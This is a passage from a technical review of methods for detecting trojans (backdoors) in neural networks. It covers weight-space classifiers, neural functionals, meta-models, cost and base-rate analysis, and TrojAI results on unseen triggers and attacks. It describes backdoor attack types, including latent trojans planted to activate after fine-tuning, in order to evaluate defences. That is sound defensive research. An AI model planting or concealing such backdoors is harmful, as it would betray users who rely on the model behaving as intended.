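| Round 11 | MobileNet, street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11 | ResNet, street scenes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11 | Vision transformer, street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

For most networks trained from scratch, a classifier does no better than guessing without sorting and becomes a usable detector with it, but sorting makes detection worse on fine-tuned networks. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so each neuron of the pretrained network is still recognisable at the same position in every network fine-tuned from it, and sorting discards the information that position carries. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) names a shared starting point as one of the standard ways around permutation symmetry.

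The size of the loss is uncertain, however. On the round 11 leaderboard, the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99, which is hard to reconcile with 0.80 and 0.81 for two of the round's three architectures. In round 15, the other set of fine-tuned networks where sorting clearly mattered, AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.81.

Random starting weights don't always make sorting necessary either. The unsorted classifier was perfect on the CIFAR-100 networks and scored 1.00 and 0.89 in the two game-playing rounds, equal to or slightly better than the sorted one. Huster and colleagues don't discuss these exceptions. One possible reason is that some positions mean the same thing in every network. The last layer's rows follow the order of the classes, or of the possible moves in a game, so reordering the hidden neurons doesn't change that order. A trojan that raises most of the weights in a tensor would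 also be visible at almost any position.

Sorted weights resemble a very fine histogram. In round 11, SRI's 100-bin histograms had an AUC of 0.68, while sorted weights reached 0.93 even without normalisation or subtraction. Both methods discard the order of the neurons, so that alone can't explain why the histograms did worse. Huster and colleagues also tried sorting along particular dimensions, using singular vectors, and aligning the neurons of different networks before classifying them. None of these was reliably better than plain sorting.

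### Building the symmetry into the classifier

Instead of rearranging the weights, a developer can design a neural network whose output doesn't depend on their order. The SRI team in TrojAI worked out what such a network has to look like by writing an unknown function as a Taylor series, a sum of constant, linear, quadratic and higher terms. As Reese and colleagues describe it, a function of three inputs up to second order is

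y = a + Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

This has one constant, three coefficients b and nine coefficients c, or 13 in all. Now require that reordering the inputs never changes y. Swapping x₁ and x₂ must leave the function the same, so b₁ = b₂, and by the same argument all three b are equal. The three coefficients of the squares must also be equal (call them c₀), and so must the six coefficients of the mixed products (c₁). Only four free parameters remain, and the function simplifies to

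y = a + b · Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁) · Σxᵢ² + c₁ · (Σxᵢ)²

For 1,000 inputs, the general function has 1,001,001 parameters, while the invariant one still has four. Having fewer parameters is valuable in trojan detection, where the classifier has few training examples. The simplified formula also takes less computation, since it needs two sums instead of a million products.

A weight matrix has two orders to ignore, that of its rows and that of its columns. The SRI team found that sums of products over shared indices are enough to build any function with this symmetry. An example is

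Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ Xᵢₖ · Xₗₖ · Xₗⱼ

The sum runs over all columns k and all rows l, so their order has no effect, and reordering the rows or columns of X reorders those of Y in the same way. Programmers call such sums einsums, after a notation that lists the indices. The simplest one that gives a single number is the sum of the squared entries, which is the squared Frobenius norm. Longer products give sums of higher powers of the singular values, and some other einsums give quantities that the singular values don't determine. An einsum network alternates fully connected layers with layers that compute a few of these sums, and averages over rows and columns at the end.

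The team fed raw weight matrices into such a network only for the first malware round, in which the classifiers labeled PDF files. Its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the same team's histograms, so learned features can be better than one particular hand-made summary. The result is weak evidence for any broader claim, because ICSI's simple statistics had an AUC of 0.99 in the same round. The malware networks were also unusually easy to process because they had only a few small layers. For ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, the intermediate results did not fit into the 24 GB of memory on the team's graphics processor.

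### Neural functionals

The einsum networks treat each weight matrix separately, but in a whole network the matrices are linked. Reordering the neurons of layer i reorders the rows of that layer's matrix and the columns of the next one in the same way, just as the outgoing weights had to move in the two-neuron example. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, build this link into the classifier. They call any function that takes a network's weights as input a neural functional.

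Their basic layer computes a new value for every connection in the network. For the connection from neuron k to neuron j, the new value is a weighted sum of these quantities:

- the weight of the connection itself;
- the average incoming and average outgoing weight of neuron j;
- the average incoming and average outgoing weight of neuron k;
- the average weight of each matrix in the network.

All the connections in one matrix use the same coefficients, so reordering the neurons of the input network reorders the output in the same way, a property called equivariance. Several of these layers can be stacked, and averaging over all neurons at the end makes the result invariant to their order. For a network with four weight matrices and 10,000 weights, the simplest form of the layer has 34 coefficients if biases are left out, while an unrestricted linear layer would have 100 million.

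These averages keep some of the information that sorting removes. In the two-neuron example, the average incoming weights are 0.4 and 0.3, but in the other network with the same sorted list, they are 0.65 and 0.05.

The version just described also ignores the order of the input and output neurons. This is wrong for most classifiers, since class 3 is not interchangeable with class 7. Zhou and colleagues therefore add markers for the position of each input and output. They also describe a more exact layer that treats only the hidden neurons as interchangeable, but its number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of inputs and outputs.

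They tested both on predicting the accuracy of thousands of small image classifiers from their weights. On networks trained on grey-scale CIFAR-10 images, the exact version reached a Kendall's τ of 0.934, compared with 0.915 for a predictor that used simple weight statistics. The gap was larger on networks trained on house-number images, at 0.931 to 0.843. The advantage of processing raw weights depends on the collection of networks, as it did in TrojAI.

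Zhou and colleagues did not test trojan detection, and research on weight-space learning has mostly addressed other problems since. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) lists eight typical tasks, including predicting accuracy, choosing which weights to prune and editing networks that store images, but not detecting trojans. Later work has mainly removed technical limits. The first equivariant designs handled only simple feedforward networks, and *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) extends them to other architectures. SANE, described in *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), processes the weights of larger networks in windows, which might ease the kind of memory problem that stopped the einsum networks.

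### Meta-models trained on weights

*Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco, Alex and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to detect trojans from weights, using about 4,000 clean and trojaned CIFAR-10 classifiers. The meta-model recognised the trojaned ones with over 99% accuracy when the triggers came from the same distribution as in training, but the paper reports only "some success" on other kinds of trigger. As with the litmus patterns, the high accuracy was obtained on a collection of very similar networks.

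Such a score doesn't show whether the meta-model has learned something about how the networks behave or only a statistic that happens to differ between them. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) tests this on a task without trojans. Atkinson took a pretrained image network with 1.2 million weights, reset the last 400,000 and trained 60,000 copies, each to distinguish one randomly chosen class of images from 999 others. A transformer with 400 million parameters then had to name each copy's class from its retrained weights.

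At first the meta-model memorised its training networks, and the correct class was among its top ten guesses for only 47% of new networks. Atkinson then added copies of each network with the neurons reordered and the outgoing weights moved to match, so that the copies behaved exactly like the original. Results kept improving up to 400 copies per network. The correct class was then in the top ten 86.2% of the time and ranked first 71.3% of the time. This is less elegant than other ways of handling permutation symmetry, but it works with any architecture that has interchangeable neurons.

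He reordered neurons without moving their outgoing weights, which scrambles what a network computes but leaves each layer's statistics unchanged. A meta-model's accuracy should then drop to chance if it had learned the networks' behaviour, and stay the same if it relied on layer statistics. Accuracy fell with each layer he scrambled, but was still far above chance after one. Nobody seems to have run this test on a trojan detector, though it requires only the detector and its test networks. A detector that still flags scrambled networks, whose trojans no longer work, must be relying on traces of the training process.

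### Training a language model to read weights

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, use a language model as the meta-model and train it without any networks labelled as trojaned. Their target networks are one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights that sort short token sequences into ten classes. A learned linear map turns each row of a weight matrix into a vector the same size as the language model's word vectors, and a tag marks which matrix the row came from. The language model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, receives these vectors followed by a question in plain English.

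Kabra and colleagues first tested whether the language model could use the weights at all, by training it to predict a target network's output. When it had to compute the whole feed-forward block in one step, its accuracy stopped at 45%. A classifier that ignored that block's weights and used only its input reached 45.1%, so the language model had learned to predict the output without using them. They then trained it only to multiply a weight matrix by a vector and used ordinary code for the remaining operations. With five such multiplications per input, the combined system reproduced the outputs of unseen networks with 99% accuracy.

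The second phase used about 4,400 networks, some healthy and the others each with one deliberate defect, such as dead neurons, added noise or an artificially strengthened attention layer. The language model was trained on 17 questions about these networks, for example whether the classifier weights are balanced across classes. To judge a suspect network, the defender asks the language model 13 of these questions and combines the answers into a score.

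The language model reached an AUC of 0.93 on 50 clean networks and 50 trojaned ones whose trigger was a single token at the start of the sequence. At the threshold where it caught 94% of the trojaned networks, it also flagged 20% of the clean ones, which is too many when trojans are rare.

The language model's training reportedly contained no trojans, but it probably included examples of something very similar, without the label. One of the "benign" defects came from training a network on its normal task and, at the same time, on a rule that a certain token at any position leads to a certain class. Kabra and colleagues call this defect the closest harmless counterpart of a trojan, but it is hard to see how it differs from a trojan with a one-token trigger, except in intention.

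A second test mixed four kinds of trojan, and the overall AUC fell to 0.81. The table compares the language model with two simple detectors. One uses the total size of the weights, and the other combines the strength of the attention layer's value and output matrices, which determine what information passes between positions, with a measure of how far one singular value dominates.

| Trojan | Size of the weights | Attention statistics | Language model |
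|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Same, with penalties for abnormal statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger at the last position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Same as the first, 50 times less weight on the trojan in training | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

A trigger at the first position can only affect the output through the attention layer, and the simple statistics do slightly better than the language model there. (Elsewhere in the paper, the best attention statistic has an AUC of 0.752, apparently on a different set of networks.) A trigger at the last position can bypass attention, and the simple statistics are then close to chance. The language model's advantage is that it does not fail completely on any of the four, with scores between 0.74 and 0.89.

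It is unclear how much of this comes from the language model itself, because Kabra and colleagues did not train a smaller classifier on the same defective networks. They acknowledge that their system detects statistical side effects of a trojan rather than its mechanism. Starting from the weights learned in the simulation phase lowered the overall AUC from 0.81 to 0.73, though it helped with triggers at the first position. A general-purpose model without this training may not be able to do the task at all, and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns against treating a fine-tuned specialist's success as evidence that it can.

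Size is the larger obstacle. Atkinson observed in 2024 that every paper so far had used a medium-sized model to interpret a small or tiny one. His own meta-model had 1,000 parameters for every weight it interpreted, and the language model in *Weight Oracles* has about 1.5 million per weight. Kabra and colleagues say that feeding in a full set of weights becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters. They have not tested whether a compressed version would still show traces of a trojan.

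## What must a collection of reference models contain, and what does it cost?

Most of the detectors described so far learn from networks already labelled clean or trojaned. For small image classifiers, a defender can train thousands of these overnight. For larger networks, training the reference models can take far more compute than training the network under test. How the reference models are built also matters, because a meta-classifier may learn the builder's particular choices along with the signs of a trojan.

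### What the published collections contain

| Collection | Networks for training the detector | Networks for testing it | Architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD, per task | 2,048 clean, 2,048 trojaned | 256 clean, 256 per attack | 1 |
| Litmus patterns, MNIST | 900 | 900 | 1 |
| Litmus patterns, CIFAR-10 | 800 | 200 | 1 |
| Odysseus, CIFAR-10 part | 80% of over 1,000 | the other 20% | 4 |
| TrojAI, round 11 | 288 | 432 | 3 |
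| TrojAI, round 15 | 120 | 240 | 3 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, per task | 250 | released without labels | 1 |

Kolouri and colleagues' MNIST collection is the most systematic. They trained ten trojaned networks for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different source and target digits, then added 900 clean networks.

Edraki and colleagues took more care to make every trojaned network plausible. They poisoned 15% to 20% of the training images, because poisoning 50% reduced accuracy on clean images and poisoning less than 10% weakened the trojan. They placed the triggers at random positions so that a network would learn the pattern instead of the location. They also rejected any trojaned network whose accuracy on clean images was noticeably lower than a clean network's (they give two percentage points as an example), because a detector could otherwise separate the groups by accuracy alone.

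TrojAI's training sets varied much more in size than the table shows. According to Reese and colleagues, the largest held 1,656 networks that classify the sentiment of a text, and the smallest in a detection round held 11 large language models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* tested its method on rounds with 120 to 288 training networks each.

Building a collection also means training more networks than it ends up containing. Besides the 19,264 networks in TrojAI's datasets, the test team lists 28,235 leftover networks that either missed the accuracy requirements or were surplus. The largest sentiment round alone had 15,464 leftovers, compared with 2,664 networks in the dataset.

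### Why weak reference models can be good enough

MNTD's reference models are far from plausible products, because Xu and colleagues allow the defender only 2% of the training data, against the attacker's 50%. The table shows the accuracy of clean networks on both sides, next to MNTD's detection AUC for trojans with small triggers. (For the electricity data, the two accuracy columns also contain AUCs, because the classes are unbalanced.)

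| Task | Reference models | Networks under test | Detection AUC × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.1% | 98.5% | 99.8 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 39.3% | 61.3% | 92.0 |
| Speech | 66.0% | 83.4% | 99.9 |
| Electricity | 79.7% | 95.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews | 72.6% | 74.7% | 89.2 |

Reference models can be poor at their task as long as the clean and trojaned ones differ in a way that also appears in the networks under test. MNTD separated clean from trojaned speech networks almost perfectly despite an accuracy gap of 17 points, while the film-review networks had the smallest gap and the lowest detection score. The five tasks differ in too many other ways to show how much accuracy matters, but detection can work well even with a large gap.

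Xu and colleagues also tried training reference models on different datasets. They replaced MNIST with USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 with ten matching classes from TinyImageNet. These reference models reached 82% accuracy on MNIST and 34% on CIFAR-10. On digits, detection AUC barely fell, staying at 98.8 or above. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 92.0 to 83.4 for small triggers and from 95.5 to 93.8 for blended ones. A defender without any of the original data can therefore use the method, with some loss in detection performance.

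### From fourteen hours to eleven years

Training one digit network took Xu and colleagues about 12 seconds on a single graphics card, and training the meta-classifier took 125 seconds. The total preparation time is

4,096 × 12 + 125 = 49,277 seconds

or just under 14 hours. The 512 extra networks they used for validation would add about 1.7 hours. After that, MNTD needs 2.6 milliseconds for each suspect network. The other methods need no reference models but start again with every suspect. Activation Clustering took 27 seconds per network, Spectral Signatures 43, Neural Cleanse 57 and STRIP 739.

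At these speeds, MNTD takes less total time than STRIP once the defender has 67 networks to check, and less than Neural Cleanse after about 860. It saves no time for someone checking a single network. The operator of a model repository, whom Xu and colleagues name as a possible user, might check thousands of networks for the same task after preparing only once. A new task requires a new collection, however.

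The preparation time is proportional to the time needed to train one network. If each reference model took a day to train, 4,096 of them would take 11.2 years on one machine, or 41 days on a hundred machines. A collection of 128 clean and 128 trojaned networks would take 256 days on one machine.

Training on less data also saves time. Suppose the vendor's network takes a day to train on half of the available data. A reference model trained for the same number of passes over 2% of the data would take about 58 minutes, and 4,096 of them would take 164 days. But 2% may not be enough for a harder task. When Xu and colleagues moved to larger photographs of dogs and cats, they gave the defender 10% of the data because the networks were harder to train. They also cut the collection to 64 networks per architecture to save time.

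Storage also becomes a problem. The whole TrojAI collection takes up 3.3 terabytes, or about 170 megabytes per network on average. One round of 24 large language models accounts for 305 gigabytes of that, or nearly 13 gigabytes per model. A set of 4,096 such models would need 52 terabytes.

### How many networks are enough?

Xu and colleagues got good results on digits and CIFAR-10 with only 128 clean and 128 trojaned reference models, and AUC kept rising as they added more. For digits, training 256 models takes about 51 minutes instead of 14 hours, so a defender can start with a small set and add models until the improvement no longer justifies the extra training time.

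The linear classifier on raw weights can work with even fewer training networks. On the networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, Huster and colleagues found that a few were enough for some architectures, and that their method generally needed about 50. They also trained 400 networks on Fashion-MNIST from random weights. With 20 of these as training networks, the classifier reached an AUC above 0.95 for both architectures after they sorted the weights, but results stayed poor without sorting.

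Fashion-MNIST was an easy case, though, because there were only two triggers, both worked on 100% of triggered images, and the networks were small. In Round 9 of TrojAI, which had three language tasks and three architectures per task, Huster and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the nine combinations. That left about 23 of the 210 training networks for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did relatively poorly.

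To test whether the small training sets were to blame, they added the round's test networks to the training data and evaluated on a third group. Based on the 420 test networks that Reese and colleagues list, each classifier then had about 70 networks to train on. Every classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77. So 70 networks were still too few for a good detector in round 9, although 20 were plenty for Fashion-MNIST. Huster and colleagues suspect that large networks with spare capacity can hold a trojan without much visible change to their weights. If so, adding reference models would help less as networks grow.

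The total size of a collection can also overstate how many networks a classifier can train on. A classifier on raw weights needs a single architecture, so the 288 training networks of round 11 provide only about 96 for each of the round's three architectures. MNTD can pool networks of different architectures as long as they have the same classes.

### Learning the builder's habits

The builder's choices can create accidental differences between clean and trojaned reference models, and a meta-classifier can use any of these as a shortcut. Test networks from the same builder will usually contain the same differences, so the test score will be high whether or not the meta-classifier has learned to detect trojans.

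MNTD's procedure probably gives trojaned reference models more training than clean ones, because it adds the altered images to the originals. On CIFAR-10, the defender's 2% of the training set is 1,000 images, so a clean reference model trains on 1,000 images and a trojaned one on 1,050 to 1,500. With batches of 100 images, one pass over the data takes 10 steps for the clean model and up to 15 for the trojaned one. If both train for the same number of passes, the trojaned model gets up to 50% more training steps.

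Erichson and colleagues found that training length affects a network's outputs, including its confidence on noise. A meta-classifier could therefore detect the trojaned networks' longer training instead of the trojan. The attacker's networks in MNTD's tests were also trained for longer, so using this shortcut would have raised its score. Adding unaltered copies of examples to the clean networks' training data would equalise the number of steps. It is unknown how much of MNTD's score depends on training length.

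The choice of starting weights also matters. In TrojAI's later image rounds, networks of the same architecture started from the same pretrained weights, which Reese and colleagues say made detection easier in some ways, especially for weight analysis. A classifier trained on such a collection learns which positions in that pretrained network tend to change. If the suspect network started from a different pretrained network, the same positions belong to unrelated neurons, so the learned coefficients don't apply.

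The mixture of training data can mislead a detector in the same way. If a builder used one dataset more often for trojaned networks than for clean ones, a detector could flag networks because they were trained on that dataset. Edraki and colleagues trained every Odysseus network from scratch to avoid bias in the collection, and they varied the architecture and the trigger. This leaves fewer possible shortcuts, but one team still chose the training settings for all 3,460 networks. Keeping the test triggers separate, as Kolouri and colleagues did, stops a detector from scoring well by memorising triggers, but the builder's other habits still affect both the training and test sets. A stricter test uses networks built by somebody else, or at least for a different purpose.

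### Detector overfitting in TrojAI

The TrojAI test team came close to that stricter test in an experiment that Reese and colleagues describe under the heading "Detector Overfitting". The team looked for both overfitting and over-specialisation. An overfitted detector has memorised the networks in its training set, so it does worse on new networks from the same round. An over-specialised detector works on networks from its own round but fails on those from other rounds.

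To measure over-specialisation, the team ran each detector submitted in three image rounds, round 2 (August 2020), round 3 (December 2020) and round 4 (February 2021), on the networks of all three. The rounds were closely related. According to Edraki and colleagues, for example, round 3 differed from round 2 mainly in that the builders had trained its networks to resist adversarial examples.

Most detectors still did best on the round they were submitted to. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team's round 2 detectors did well on round 2, transferred slightly to round 3 and did poorly on round 4. The ARM-UCSD team's round 3 detectors and SRI's round 4 detectors did well on their own rounds and poorly on the other two.

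The best result came from some of Perspecta-PurdueRutgers' round 4 detectors, which also did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme because the team's detectors became more general with each round. But the team had already worked on rounds 2 and 3 when it built these detectors. A defender cares more about networks created after the detector, and no detector from round 2 or 3 did well on round 4.

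To measure overfitting, the team ran successive round 4 submissions on the 1,007 training networks and on two hidden sets of 288 networks each. Participants could submit repeatedly for scoring on one hidden set, the test set. The other, the holdout set, was reserved for the best detectors. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's first submission did poorly, and its next three scored very well on the training networks but badly on both hidden sets. Its fifth scored worse than those three on the training networks but better on both hidden sets, and it passed the threshold for beating the round. SRI's last submission showed a similar tradeoff.

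Detectors did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. This suggests that the teams did not use their repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the test networks.

The experiment tested whatever detectors the teams had submitted, not only meta-classifiers. It shows that detectors pick up features specific to a round, but not which features, because it did not vary starting weights, training length or data mix one at a time.

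### Clean networks that look trojaned

Several detectors can misclassify the same clean network as trojaned. To find such networks, the TrojAI test team took each team's best detector in a round, provided it was accurate enough, and listed the clean test networks that at least half of these detectors classified as trojaned. The test team called these networks candidates for "natural vulnerabilities" rather than "natural trojans", because a trojan implies intent.

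In rounds 1 to 12, such networks made up between 1% and 14% of the clean ones in each round, and 126 of 1,730 (about 7%) overall. Part of this could be coincidence. If only four detectors qualified in a round and each wrongly flagged a tenth of the clean networks at random, about 5% of the clean networks would be flagged by at least two of them.

The team therefore checked whether the candidates had anything in common. For each recorded property, such as the architecture or the number of classes, they compared the candidates with 10,000 random, same-sized groups of clean networks. In round 4, only the strength of the adversarial training stood out, and it was higher for most candidates. In round 5, half of the candidates had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round. Candidates in rounds 6 and 9 also clustered on particular datasets.

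Testing dozens of properties one by one will turn up a few patterns by chance, so patterns that recurred across rounds are better evidence than any single result. But they did not appear in every round, and many networks with the same properties caused no trouble. Reese and colleagues leave open whether these datasets produce real weaknesses or are so unusual that the detectors don't generalise to them. If the second explanation is right, the grocery reviews are a data-mix problem of the kind described above.

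The test team also searched for weaknesses directly by optimising small patches to make each of round 11's traffic-sign classifiers misclassify signs in a consistent way, much as a trigger would. A patch of 48 × 48 pixels in the corner of a 256 × 256 image usually succeeded, whether or not the network had a trojan. With 16 × 16 pixels, the typical success rate was below 20%. Success rates were similar for clean and trojaned networks overall, though the trojaned ones were slightly harder to fool on average. The clearest difference came from patches placed on the sign itself and about as large as the real triggers, which worked extremely well on some trojaned networks but on no clean ones.

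A patch that fools a network is weak evidence of a trojan unless it is small and works almost every time. This matters most for trigger inversion, which searches for patches that fool the network. In round 11, however, at least half of the detectors misjudged only one of the 108 clean test networks, so a clean network can be vulnerable to such patches without causing false alarms.

### When trojans are rare

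Trojans are presumably far rarer in a real model repository than in these collections, so most flags there would be false. If 10 of 1,000 networks are trojaned, a detector that catches 95% of trojaned networks and flags 5% of clean ones will flag, on average, 9.5 trojaned networks and 49.5 clean ones. Only about 16% of its flags would be correct.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%, and for nine in ten to be correct, it would have to be about 0.1%. If a detector raises no false alarm on n clean networks, the defender can be 95% confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below roughly 3/n. At best, the 108 clean test networks of round 11 could show that the rate is below 2.8%, and the 256 clean networks in each of MNTD's tests could show that it is below 1.2%. Confirming a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean networks with no false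 alarms. At a day of training per network, that is more than eight years on one machine, in addition to the time needed to train the reference models.

A defender can usually reduce false alarms by raising the threshold and accepting more missed trojans, but only if the detector's scores are fine-grained enough. In TrojAI's round 3, some submitted detectors gave every test network a score of either 0.1 or 0.9, so defenders had no stricter threshold to use.

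Another option is to follow a fast detector with a slow one. In the example, running Neural Cleanse on the 59 flagged networks would take 56 minutes at the speed Xu and colleagues measured, compared with 16 hours for all 1,000. The second check removes only the false alarms that the two detectors don't share. Clean networks with natural weaknesses are the most likely to be flagged by both.

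## Do the detectors work on triggers, attacks and architectures they were not trained on?

Most of the scores so far come from test networks that resemble the reference models, often because the same team built both. An attacker's network may have a different trigger, goal, architecture or training data. Several teams have tested their detectors by changing only one of these, and most of the detectors' scores fell only slightly. In round 13 of TrojAI, several things changed at once, and only one method scored above 0.8.

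### New triggers

The triggers in MNTD's reference models are either small squares or faint patterns that cover the whole image. Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on six other triggers and trained 256 trojaned networks for each. The table gives AUC times 100 and includes the small squares for comparison.

| Trigger | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Small squares, as in the reference models | 99.77 | 91.95 |
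| Apple shape | 96.73 | 89.38 |
| Marks in the corners | 98.74 | 93.09 |
| Diagonal | 99.80 | 97.57 |
| Heart shape | 99.01 | 93.82 |
| Watermark | 99.93 | 97.32 |
| One pixel in each corner | 100.00 | 96.97 |

On photographs, MNTD scored higher on five of the six new triggers than on the familiar squares, so new triggers aren't necessarily harder to detect. Xu and colleagues stress that the first five shapes change many more pixels than the squares, which cover 25 at most. But bigger triggers may be easier to detect because they leave a bigger trace. Most of the new triggers are also between the two kinds MNTD was trained on in size, because a fifth of the trojaned reference models had a pattern covering the whole image.

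The results on other kinds of data were similar. For speech, the trigger changed three stretches of the recording, and AUC fell from 99.90 to 93.21. For electricity records, it set electricity use between 9 and 10 on weekday mornings to zero, and AUC rose from 98.10 to 100. For film reviews, it added "yes" at the start and "oh" at the end, and AUC rose from 89.23 to 94.32. Within each test, all the trojaned networks had the same trigger, so the scores measure how detectable three particular triggers are. This is weaker evidence than 256 different triggers would provide.

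Litmus patterns lost more than MNTD when the trigger changed size. Kolouri and colleagues learned five patterns on traffic-sign networks with 7 × 7 triggers and tested them on networks with 5 × 5 triggers, which gave an AUC of 0.83. The reverse gave 0.80. In the ordinary test, five patterns had scored 0.88 on one architecture and 0.96 on the other, so the change of size lowered the AUC by between 0.05 and 0.16. One plausible reason is that their reference models all had triggers of one size, while MNTD's varied.

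The ordinary litmus test was also stricter than most because, on traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, Kolouri and colleagues used different patches and different pairs of source and target class for the reference and test networks. A detector could not score well just by learning which class pairs are common in trojaned networks.

The cleanest test of weight analysis on an unseen trigger is in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. Huster and colleagues trained their linear classifier on Fashion-MNIST networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with another. One trigger is a checkerboard that changes few pixels, and the other is a watermark that changes many pixels slightly.

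| Network | Training trigger | Test trigger | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The classifier without sorting did badly on these networks even when the triggers matched, so its scores don't show how well it handles new triggers. With sorting, only one of the four combinations shows a clear drop in performance. The two triggers are quite different, so the classifier may have learned something that both leave in the weights. But it could also do fairly well by learning what the clean networks look like, because Huster and colleagues took those in both halves from the same batch and only the trojaned networks changed.

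### New goals and attack methods

All of MNTD's trojaned reference models were trained on poisoned data and classify every triggered input as one target label. Xu and colleagues tested three attacks that each break one of these patterns, including the all-to-all attack and the parameter attack. The parameter attack is the TrojanNN method that Fields and colleagues also tested. The attacker doesn't need the training set because they retrain the network on inputs reconstructed from the network itself.

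The third is a latent attack, in which the trojan does not work until the user fine-tunes the released network. The attacker guesses which task the user will fine-tune for, includes it in the training, plants the trojan, and then removes the traces of the task.

| Attack | MNTD, digits / photographs | One-class MNTD | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small squares, one target | 99.77 / 91.95 | 61.63 / 63.99 | 92.43 / 53.71 |
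| All-to-all | 99.95 / 98.62 | 97.09 / 70.38 | 51.46 / 52.34 |
| Parameter | 99.99 / 98.87 | ≤50 / ≤50 | ≤50 / 53.12 |
| Latent | 99.07 / 92.78 | 98.83 / ≤50 | 95.02 / 83.79 |

MNTD scored at least as well on these attacks as on the one it was trained on, except for a small drop on latent attacks against digit networks. It also scored 100 on all-to-all trojans in the electricity data. Xu and colleagues left out the other tasks because the attacks mostly failed on them.

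All-to-all trojans may be easier to detect than single-target ones, which would make them a less demanding test than they appear. On digits, the one-class version, which is never trained on a trojaned network, scored 61.63 on single-target trojans and 97.09 on all-to-all ones. This suggests that all-to-all networks differ more from clean ones, which would make sense because they still have to recognise the original class when the trigger is present and then give a different answer for each class.

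The latent result applies only to trojans that were already active, because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the reference models and the suspect networks to the user's task before they ran the detector. The experiment didn't cover the dormant version, and the operator of a model repository would usually check the file before anyone fine-tunes it.

Two detectors from 2026, DFBScanner and Kabra and colleagues' language model, also had some success without labelled examples of every attack, but neither test changed the architecture or the task.

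### New architectures and new data

Detectors that use a network's outputs, unlike classifiers on raw weights, can work across architectures.

Xu and colleagues trained networks of six architectures to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. They tested MNTD on each architecture after training it on networks of the other five, using 32 clean and 32 trojaned networks per architecture. That makes 320 training networks, but Xu and colleagues report 640.

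| Suspect architecture | AUC × 100 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.25 |
| DenseNet-169 | 82.03 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.98 |
| GoogLeNet | 85.94 |
| MobileNet v2 | 87.89 |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.84 |

These scores are well above chance, but each was measured on only 16 clean and 16 trojaned networks. At that sample size, an AUC around 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the differences between the rows could easily be noise. There is also no score for reference models of the same architecture on this task, so we can't tell how much the change of architecture lowers the AUC.

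ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are similar, as are the two DenseNets, so four of the six suspects had a similar architecture among the reference models. GoogLeNet and MobileNet didn't, and they scored no worse than the others, which suggests that MNTD can work without similar reference models. However, MNTD with black-box access did poorly on Edraki and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, even though the training and test sets contained the same four architectures. The more likely cause was the variety within the collection, which also covered many triggers and ways of changing the labels.

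Kolouri and colleagues applied litmus patterns learned on one fixed traffic-sign architecture to randomly varied ones. They trained 600 VGG-type networks with random depth and random numbers of filters and fully connected units, and 400 ResNet-type networks with random depth and numbers of filters. Half of each group was trojaned. The patterns still detected trojans in random networks of the same type. They also worked from VGG to ResNet and from ResNet to VGG, but less well, and the researchers recommend learning the patterns on the type of network under test.

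According to Reese and colleagues, the SRI team in TrojAI made its weight-based classifier ignore the order of a network's layers, partly so that it would work on unseen architectures. The team reasoned that a trojan in part of a network often makes the whole network behave as trojaned. Reese and colleagues concede that this assumption may be too strong, and the team's weight detectors often did not lead the rankings.

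MNTD's detection performance fell only moderately when Xu and colleagues trained its reference models on substitute datasets. The substitutes matched the original data loosely. For example, the researchers used rockets and camels because their source of photographs had no aeroplanes or horses. However, they kept ten classes in the same order, as MNTD requires.

Compression is another likely difference. Many people download networks that have been compressed by removing some of the weights (pruning) or storing the weights at lower precision (quantization). Reese and colleagues warn that either step can change the weight distribution in ways that resemble or hide a trojan. A weight detector would therefore need reference models compressed in the same way.

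### Round 13

Round 13 of TrojAI used object detectors, which are networks that find and label the objects in a scene. Its training and test networks had different distributions and triggers. The table compares the results of Huster and colleagues with those of the other TrojAI teams.

| Method | What the detector uses | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, seven versions | Individual weights | 0.51–0.56 | 0.71–1.14 |
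| SRI, gradients | Histograms of loss gradients on inputs with candidate triggers | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| ICSI | Statistics of the weights | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| SRI, confusion matrices | Misclassifications on inputs with candidate triggers | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Best method | Trigger inversion | 0.93 | 0.28 |

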